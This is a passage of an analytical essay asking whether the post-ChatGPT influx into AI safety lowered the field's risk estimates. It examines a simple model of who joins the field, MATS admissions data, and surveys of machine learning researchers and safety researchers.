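where p is their estimate of the risk, b is the value of the other benefits (pay, papers, status) and k is the cost, such as a better-paid job they give up or the ridicule of colleagues. All three are on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody really adds a probability to a salary, but the rule captures the idea that ordinary benefits can make up for a lack of worry. It also means that a person joins only if their estimate is above k − b, which works like a bar.

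An invented source population (the group from which entrants come) has 100 people. Fifty of them put the risk at 2%, 30 at 10%, 15 at 30% and 5 at 70%, so the average is 12%. With k = 0.50 and b = 0.25, the bar is 25%. Although nobody is turned away, only the 20 people above the bar join, and their average estimate is 40%, more than three times that of the source population.

This small field could grow in several ways. If pay and status improve so that b rises to 0.42, the bar drops to 8% and the 30 people at 10% join as well. Or b could stay at 0.25 while events, such as a startling new AI system, move 20 people from 10% to 30%, above the old bar. The source population could also double in size with the same mix of views.

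| Situation | Members | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Share above 50% | Newcomers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 40% | 30% | 25% | – |
| Better pay and status | 50 | 22% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Alarming events | 40 | 35% | 30% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Population doubles | 40 | 40% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

The field at least doubles in every case, so you can't tell the cause from growth alone. You can't tell it from a fall in the average either, because even converts, who arrive at 30%, somewhat lower the existing members' average of 40%. Meanwhile the average in the whole population has risen from 12% to 16%, so people in the field can look calmer while people in general become more worried.

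Converts can also raise the field's average. If the same events had moved those 20 people to 70%, the average would have risen to 55%. But something that worries many people a little will mostly bring in people who are only just worried enough to join, and they will tend to be less worried than those who were well past that point.

The three kinds of growth differ clearly only in the newcomers' own averages (last column), which surveys leave out.

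Reducing the drawbacks of joining (k) has the same effect as increasing the benefits (b). If k fell from 0.50 to 0.33 and b stayed at 0.25, the bar would again be 8% and the same 50 people would join. Krueger testified that extinction was a taboo subject among AI researchers, which implies a high k. The 2023 statement by Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others probably lowered it. Selection on belief could therefore have weakened even if safety jobs had paid no better than before.

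The rule oversimplifies by giving everyone the same b and k. A doctoral student whose supervisor already has an interpretability grant has a lot to gain from a safety paper and little to lose. Someone with a mortgage and a good job at a bank may stay out even if they put the risk of catastrophe at 70%. If b and k vary between people, some unworried people join even when the bar is high, so the early field would have included a few. The rule also assumes that more worry always makes people keener to join, but someone who is certain of catastrophe may see no point in doing research.

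### Who comes forward

In the invented population, people only select themselves, but real programmes and employers also screen applicants, and the two kinds of selection can work against each other. Suppose b is 0.42, so 50 people apply, and a programme has 20 places. If it chooses at random, the average risk estimate among its intake will be about 22%. If it takes the 20 most worried applicants, the average will be 40%, the same as when the benefits were poor and only worried people came. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes a similar argument about ability, that if outreach attracts weaker people, programmes such as ARENA and MATS can enforce high standards at the next stage.

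Institutions also influence who applies. In its early years, MATS aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups, whose members had already heard the arguments.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 suggests how strong self-selection can be. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both, the mean estimate before the talk was about 50%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% in answer to a similar question.

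Self-selection can't explain that whole gap. Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates, and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and the Harvard audience was not made up of AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, and another 15% were retired.

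A second question allows a better comparison because it used the same wording as earlier polls, taken unchanged from the 2023 statement on extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the earlier polls, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. The polls still differ in date and population.

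Kestin and Soares also found that, before the lecture, people who had heard little about the arguments gave similar estimates to people who had heard a great deal. So the audience's worry doesn't seem to have come from long study. An evening lecture offers no salary and nothing to put on a CV, so the main reasons to go are worry and curiosity. In that respect the audience resembles the early field more than it resembles applicants for a well-paid safety job.

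The same mechanism is behind an older objection to the field's high estimates. Critics say it is unsurprising that people who work on AI safety are concerned, because concern brought them there. They compare safety researchers to theologians, who mostly believe in God, but whose belief is poor evidence that God exists because atheists seldom take up theology. On this view, the people to listen to are those who spent their careers making AI more capable and then changed their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did.

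The objection is a fair warning about averages, but selection can't show that the people selected are wrong. Astronomers who study asteroid impacts presumably worry about them more than other astronomers do, but that doesn't make the danger less real. AI researchers in general aren't a neutral comparison group either. Kestin and Soares note that career choice could bias these researchers' estimates downwards. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone might well have chosen a different career.

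Sceptics use selection to discount the older field's high estimates, and worried people now use it to discount any fall since. It would be odd to accept one argument and reject the other. If worry determined who joined the early field, the average estimate was bound to move towards the average in the population it recruits from as less worried people joined, and this part of the fall gives no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

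### Whom MATS picks

The best data on screening are about MATS, the mentoring programme whose participants' beliefs were in dispute. Its website lists strong motivation to contribute to AI safety as a primary requirement, along with evidence of aptitude or relevant experience. In January 2026, it advised people to reconsider applying if they mainly wanted an academic credential or a signal for their résumé (MATS, 2026). But careerists who read this advice can leave those motives out of their applications, so it is better to look at whom the programme chose.

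A detailed analysis of MATS admissions for summer 2026 appeared that May. Somebody at MATS very probably produced its overview, MATS (2026), since it uses application records that only MATS should have, makes recommendations for the next round in the first person, and mentions colleagues whose names match people on the staff page. But it names no author and is not on the programme's website, and it is unclear whether MATS approved it for publication. Some of its written conclusions disagree with its tables, so the tables are the better guide.

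MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied and 804 reached review by mentors. Mentors then ranked the people they wanted to work with. In total, 189 applicants were ranked by at least one group of mentors, and 126 of those received offers. Being ranked is a better sign of mentors' approval than receiving an offer, because the number of offers depends on how many places there are.

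The application form asked people to rank a set of AI risks. MATS scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by this score.

| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Share ranked by mentors | Share at least tested, interviewed or ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
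| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% | 26.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 26.9% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% | 30.7% |

Mentors ranked the applicants who agreed most four times as often as those who agreed least. This raised the average score only from about 69 among all applicants to about 77 among those ranked. Even in the highest-scoring fifth, mentors did not rank 85% of the applicants.

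Another way to measure the filter is to pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random and see how often the ranked one has the higher score. Chance would give 50%. The figure is about 65% for agreement on risks, but only 52.5% for the number of kinds of safety activity that applicants had taken part in. MATS suggests that a simple count is too crude because it doesn't distinguish serious involvement from a string of short courses. The length of time that applicants had been engaged with AI safety was a better predictor, at about 60%, though only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer.

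The agreement score does not measure p(doom). An applicant can rank loss of control as the top risk and still give it a 1% chance, while another might rank misuse by terrorists first and expect catastrophe from several causes. The score may also partly reflect preparation. MATS wants applicants to know the field about as well as someone who has taken an introductory course, and such a person will have a fair idea of which risks the organisers worry about most.

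Agreement may also correlate with skill. Applicants for empirical research, the largest track, had to pass a stage in which a language model graded their materials. Research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests whether agreement helps predict who gets ranked once this score is known. Among the applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, adding agreement improved the prediction from about 68% to 70.5% on the same measure. The confidence interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to about six points, so agreement may have added nothing.

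The skill score could still select for belief indirectly. The programme gave full credit for research experience directly relevant to the mentors' topics, but only 60% credit for experience distant from them. A good plasma physicist would therefore score lower than an equally good researcher who had already moved into safety. If researchers had made that move because they were worried about AI, the programme would favour worried people without asking anyone what they believed.

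References can have a similar effect. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of this gap is an artefact, since many people who dropped out early never supplied any references. But mentors ranked only 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic machine learning. People usually have to work or study with a safety organisation to get a reference from one, so MATS's selection partly reflects whom those organisations took on. MATS will therefore tend to favour people who share the organisations' worries, or people who program well, depending on which the organisations prefer.

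Even if agreement were a perfect stand-in for belief, a fourfold preference would only partly offset a wider intake. The 50 people who apply when b is 0.42 have an average estimate of 22%. If the programme takes a quarter of those at 10%, half of those at 30% and everyone at 70%, it fills 20 places and the average rises to about 33%, which is still below the original field's 40%.

### Whether the filter has weakened

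These figures describe one round of admissions in 2026, so they can't show whether selection on belief used to be stronger. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a page of the same analysis, covers earlier rounds, from the sixth cohort to the tenth. Completed applications fell from 1,184 to 878 between the sixth and seventh cohorts, and reached 2,210 by the tenth. The rest of the page is mostly about education, and it has no data on beliefs.

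Even the education figures need careful reading. According to the commentary, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but in the table it fell from 44% to 35%. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then apparently dropped to 8% in the fifth. But the last column adds up to only 75%, so the drop may just be missing data. All five cohorts applied after ChatGPT came out, so there is no earlier group to compare them with.

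In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd cited a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 as evidence of rising standards. Habryka replied that one would also expect the rate to fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons. The numbers of applicants and offers for summer 2026 imply a rate of 5.7%.

A programme that takes one applicant in three may end up full of worried people if hardly anyone else applies, while one that takes one in twenty may not if it selects for coding skill. MATS reports in its overview that scores on a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, but didn't predict how highly mentors later rated the people admitted. Skill hasn't entirely replaced agreement on risks, though. Among the applicants for empirical research whom mentors reviewed in 2026, such agreement predicted a ranking about as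 well as the coding test did, at roughly 61% each.

There are some signs that the programme now appeals to a broader group. An older description of the ideal applicant, posted by Kidd, included strong motivation to pursue a career in alignment research, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". The list that MATS published in January 2026 includes strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research but omits the phrase about catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence on its own, because MATS still stresses in the same announcement that the risks from unaligned AI are urgent.

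The benefits have grown too. The summer 2026 MATS programme came with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing and free housing. For winter 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, again with free housing. This raises b in the joining rule, at least for students. It may do little for an engineer whose salary elsewhere has also gone up.

MATS still tries to find out why people apply. Reviewers scored applicants to the eighth and ninth cohorts on "AI safety motivation", according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and the tenth cohort had the agreement score. The analysis also cites an internal memo that argues for stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety.

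Mentors might have noticed if commitment had collapsed. They rate participants on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives only the average of the four, which was 7.2 out of 10 in the sixth cohort and 7.5 in the ninth. A two-point drop in mission alignment would have lowered that average by half a point, so higher marks elsewhere would have had to offset any large fall. But mentors who think well of someone tend to rate them higher on everything, so a brilliant programmer with no opinion about extinction could easily get a high mark for mission alignment.

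There is less evidence from other employers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found "hyper-selective hiring", with AI automation raising the standard for what a human has to contribute. That suggests strong selection on ability and experience, which could keep out worried people as easily as unworried ones. AI companies and government institutes account for many of the new posts, but they don't seem to have published comparable data on their applicants.

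For the core field, premise 3 is plausible but unproven. The main reason to believe it is indirect. After 2022 there were more jobs, more grants and less stigma, all of which lower the bar. The supply of people who were already very worried was also limited. In the invented population, only 20 people clear the original bar. Once they have joined, the field can grow only if the bar drops, more people become worried or the population gets bigger. All three probably happened. Machine learning as a whole was expanding, so some of the growth may have come from a larger population with much the same views.

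Entry to the wider field hardly depends on what people believe about catastrophic risk. A conference reviewer judges a paper on adversarial robustness by its methods and results, and has no reason to ask how likely its authors think a catastrophe is. A university can hire them on the same basis. Their estimates should therefore be much closer to those of machine learning researchers in general than to those of people who joined when safety work was bad for a career.

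## What machine learning researchers and laboratory staff think of the risk

Surveys don't report newcomers' estimates separately, so the best substitute is the views of the groups they come from. Many technical recruits come from machine learning, at universities or companies. Those who joined for the research or the salary probably gave much the same estimates as their former colleagues.

### Three surveys of conference authors

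The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the main machine learning conferences since 2016. In summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the group wrote to half the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before and got 738 replies, a 17% response rate. In October 2023 it wrote to authors from five conferences and a journal and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher.

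AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. In all three years, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, they also gave a direct probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question came in several versions, and each respondent saw only one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

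| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | not asked | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | not asked | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

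The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the share who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. In 2023 only one respondent in ten gave even 25% or more, so the share at 50% or more had probably shrunk.

It is hard to say whether researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the average probability for extremely good outcomes fell too, so people had moved away from both extremes, and answers to the direct questions barely changed. Respondents did not think disaster was much more likely, even though the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every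 task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Under the joining rule, alarming events can bring in newcomers by pushing more people's estimates over the bar. ChatGPT alarmed some researchers, including famous ones, but the surveys show no general rise in estimates among conference authors by late 2023.

The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023, 54% thought that a central argument for worrying about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many of these people must have given low probabilities of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and thinks safety work deserves more money fits the common claim about newcomers.

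But the same population also contains many worried people. AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors for its 2023 survey. If the respondents were typical, roughly 2,200 of those authors put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more, twice the number of people McAleese counted in the entire core field in 2025. The core field could therefore have filled all its new technical posts with worried researchers. Most of these researchers presumably had other jobs they liked, and nobody knows how many applied.

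### Disputes over the 5%

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction gave no mechanism for it. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, who have long worried about AI.

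The results partly support the complaint about wording. If people die out because they cannot control AI, AI has caused their extinction, so the third question in the table describes a special case of the second, and its probability can't be higher. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median answer to the third question was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader one. Naming a mechanism seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Van Erven might have taken a question that named a mechanism more seriously, but it would probably have led to a more alarming headline.

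Wording had a far larger effect in a separate study of college graduates, cited by Grace and her colleagues. People gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of improbable events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect. Her reply makes it unlikely that thousands of researchers mistyped a tiny number, but it doesn't show that they had a settled view before taking the survey.

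Alarmed people may also have been more likely to respond. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had no obvious reason to respond out of concern. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

That check can't detect people who stayed away because they thought the questions were silly, as Dietterich more or less did. But they could have had only a limited effect on the results. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. If all of them had left in protest and would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero, about 49% of the enlarged group would still have answered 5% or more, compared with 58% in the published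 results, and the median would have been a little below 5%. About 15,000 others never opened the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few of them can have been avoiding questions about extinction, unless they recognised the organisers.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspected that busy senior researchers would do the same, leaving junior ones to answer. She may well be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish at those conferences may think differently about extinction, and some of them now publish on safety.

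Other surveys from around the same time gave somewhat lower medians. In 2019, a different team asked conference authors a similar five-outcome question and got a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Overall, the median researcher of those years gave a figure in the low single digits, or up to 10% with some wordings.

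AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". A comment on the prediction market Manifold in spring 2026 described them as still unpublished, and no later sign of them has turned up. So the latest published round dates from October 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

In 2025, the creator of Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* polled 21 people at the ICLR conference and got a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. If the answers varied about as much as in 2023, the margin of error on the mean is around ten points either way, so the result is compatible with no change since 2023 and also with a large rise.

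### A main worry and a probability

A team led from University College London seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted the 3,718 usable answers by hand and found that only 3.4% were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

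A researcher could easily contribute to both results. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95% chance that faked videos will damage elections. If someone asks what worries her most, she may well say the videos, without having changed her 5% estimate, because they are almost certain, they are already here and she can picture them. Respondents to a 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar priorities. Asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern.

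The 3.4% may also be a slight undercount. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about people losing their agency or purpose. Some of those respondents may have had permanent disaster in mind, although the published example for alignment is about trusting AI with important decisions. Even combined, the three groups make up only about 8% of answers. Grace puts the response rate of what appears to be the same survey at 4%, and notes that its organisers reported no attempt to measure non-response bias.

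A newcomer's probability estimate shows how they would affect the safety field's average. Their main worry is closer to a measure of prior conviction, since people rarely change careers over something that worries them less than spam and fake news. If the London figures are roughly right, such conviction is rare among AI researchers, so a safety team that hired them at random would get very few people who had come to prevent extinction, although half of those hired might put its probability at 5% or more.

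### Forecasts from 2026

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between May and June 2026, it asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it progresses rapidly and comes to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers:

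| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference between the 10% and the older 5% does not show that experts have become more worried, because the questions covered different outcomes. An event that killed a billion people and left seven billion alive would count for the panel, though it would not be extinction. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would count as doom in the AI Impacts questions but not in the panel's. The panel's figures also depend on an assumption about the pace of progress, and the institute's summary gives no overall probability.

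The gap between the columns is more informative. An expert who switches from expecting slow AI progress to expecting rapid progress could raise their p(doom) fivefold without changing their mind about how dangerous any given AI system would be. Experts who disagree about p(doom) may therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress.

The same experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Given those odds, they might naturally name something other than extinction as their main worry.

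### How safety researchers compare with their colleagues

Severin Field's survey of AI experts is useful here because it put the same statements to safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Field wrote to 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Despite the "P(doom)" in its title, the paper reports no probabilities. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field gives the averages by occupation:

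| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
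| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers firmly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing. If newcomers thought like academics or industry staff, they would lower the field's estimates.

The safety group probably contained only seven or eight people, though. It made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people if all 111 respondents had stated their occupation. But the published occupation percentages only work out to whole people if 86 did, which would put eight in the safety group, and every average for that group is a whole number divided by seven. By the same arithmetic, only 14 people represent industry. The gap between the safety researchers and the academics is still too large for one unusual respondent to explain. Three of seven safety researchers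 would have to switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to bring their average up to the academics' level.

Most of these safety researchers had taken part in the recent Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. Many were therefore probably new to the field, and as a group they were very concerned. This is weak evidence against the idea that newcomers generally think like the researchers around them. It fits the earlier finding that training programmes attract and select people who take these risks seriously, although members may also have learned to worry during the fellowship.

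The other groups' answers are less hostile to safety work than the first row suggests. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, though there were only 14 of them and the difference could easily be chance. Still, an engineer could think the warnings are exaggerated and take a job on a safety team.

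### Does learning about the risk make people worry?

In Field's survey, respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried, but the link was weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5% of the variation in the answers. The sample also includes the safety researchers, who know these concepts from their work and are far more worried than the rest, so a handful of people could account for much of the correlation.

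Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. In that case, unworried newcomers should become more worried as they learn, and their effect on the field's average would fade. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. If that explains the correlation between worry and familiarity with the research, teaching sceptics the vocabulary would not make them less sceptical.

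Experiments can help separate these explanations because the researcher decides who learns what. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for months in the field.

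In a similar poll of the American public, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked people for their p(doom), showed them one argument for AI risk and asked again. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3%. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest did not change them. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The organisers also tried a fake argument, which only predicted that AI would contribute to music, and participants found it one of the more compelling. The organisers call the poll "small and scrappy", and the answers are too erratic to show much about how an expert would respond to a good argument.

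Nate Soares's talk at Harvard had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares found that the audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% over the evening. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This would fit with arguments persuading people mainly the first time they hear them. However, the audience answered right after an hour with a persuasive speaker who co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

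The well-read members of the audience were no more worried than the rest when they arrived, which seems to count against the idea that learning raises concern. But the lecture mostly attracted worried people, so the uninformed people who came were probably unusually worried too. That would hide a difference that exists in the wider population.

AI Impacts' own surveys weakly support Field's result. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that the first group may have thought about the subject because they were already concerned.

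Exposure to arguments about AI risk probably changes people's views, and people who already hold those views are probably also more likely to choose safety work. The experiments show small shifts from short exposure, while safety researchers and academics in Field's study differ by almost two points on a five-point scale. It would take a lot of reading to produce a gap that large, so some of it is probably due to who chose safety work. None of these studies followed people through their first year in a safety job, the period that matters most for newcomers.

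### Laboratory staff

There is almost no direct evidence about what people at the leading AI laboratories think of the risk. None of the published results from AI Impacts, the London team, the forecasting panel or Field gives separate estimates for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. We have not found a dedicated survey of their employees either, though a company could have run one privately.

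The nearest substitute is the figure for industry as a whole. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry researchers and academics both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Karanam also found that about the same share of each group worried about existential risk. But "industry" includes people who detect fraud for banks or recommend films, and staff at a company that is trying to build AGI may think differently. Those staff have seen unreleased models, and many of them chose an employer whose leaders talk openly about existential risk. The chief executives of all three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The staff also have a financial interest in believing that the work can go well, and those who came to think otherwise may have left.

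Not knowing the lab safety staff's estimates has a limited effect on the picture of the core field. McAleese counted 105 safety jobs at the three companies, about a tenth of the core. If everyone else in the core averaged 30% and all 105 of these people put the risk at zero, the core's average would still be about 27%. With the broader tally of 373 safety staff, which also covers xAI, it would be about 22%.

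## What surveys of safety researchers found from 2021 to 2026

The best test of premise 4 would be to ask similar groups of safety researchers the same question before and after ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have done this. Two useful surveys came before ChatGPT and two came after it, but a different team ran each one and asked a different question.

### Two surveys before ChatGPT

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risks, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives to share the survey within OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

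Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports answers to two questions about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the answers he quotes, the lowest is about 2% and the highest 98%.

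Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed a similar group nine months earlier. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and got 75 replies, according to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Their public summary is mostly about which kind of catastrophe is most likely, but one of the team gave the overall estimates in the discussion under Bensinger's results. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% at any time and 5% in the next 50 years. The means were 23% and 12%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

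These results are odd, because the question with the lower answers was in some ways broader. Clarke's team counted wars and deliberate misuse if AI was a significant factor. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what was intended, yet its median answer was three times as high.

Who replied explains part of the difference. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 35% instead of 40%. In the earlier survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 22 people who told Bensinger they worked elsewhere still had a median of 26%, far above the earlier survey's 10%. Their mean was 28%, not far above the earlier 23%.

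The answer options may also have affected the estimates. Clarke's team offered 14 options below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let people write in any number, thought the many small options made low answers look normal. He also conceded that his own respondents may have given higher answers because they knew that he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high.

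The phrase "drastically less" was also vague, and the survey gave no threshold, so respondents had to choose their own. Bensinger said in the same discussion that he would count the loss of 10% of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe. Others pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term only when most of that potential is gone.

Some respondents' comments show how much an answer could depend on how they interpreted the question. One person who gave 50% for the second question thought it might include futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. On a narrower reading, they would have said about 15%. Another gave 56% but would have said 38% if they had taken the question literally.

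Many people were also unsure of their own numbers. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to rate their confidence in their estimates for the different kinds of catastrophe, and the median was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Several people told Bensinger that they might give a different answer if they thought about it longer.

Before ChatGPT, two surveys of overlapping groups, taken nine months apart, had median estimates of 10% and 30%. A change of similar size between one of them and a later survey could therefore occur without newcomers.

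### A forecast that failed before ChatGPT

Bensinger ran his survey after an argument about how worried safety researchers were. He had been repeating a forecast he made in 2017 with help from a researcher outside MIRI. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Berkeley centre, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a more than 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems.

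Nineteen of Bensinger's respondents were technical or strategy researchers who named one of those employers, though none named DeepMind. Only 11 of the 19 (58%) answered the first question with more than 10%, which was close to the forecast. Bensinger thought the result at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also cast some doubt on his original claim.

If the field did become less worried between 2017 and 2021, people who joined after ChatGPT can't have caused the change. Earlier newcomers might have, since the field was already growing, or existing members might have changed their minds. The decline that people now attribute to post-ChatGPT newcomers could then have started years before they joined.

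But nobody ran this survey in 2017, so the 80% is one man's impression of his colleagues. His forecast also excluded answers of exactly 10%, which at least two of the eight people who fell short gave. If it had said "at least 10%", at least 13 of the 19 respondents (68%) would have met it. Among the 15 technical researchers, at least 12 would have, matching the 80% he predicted.

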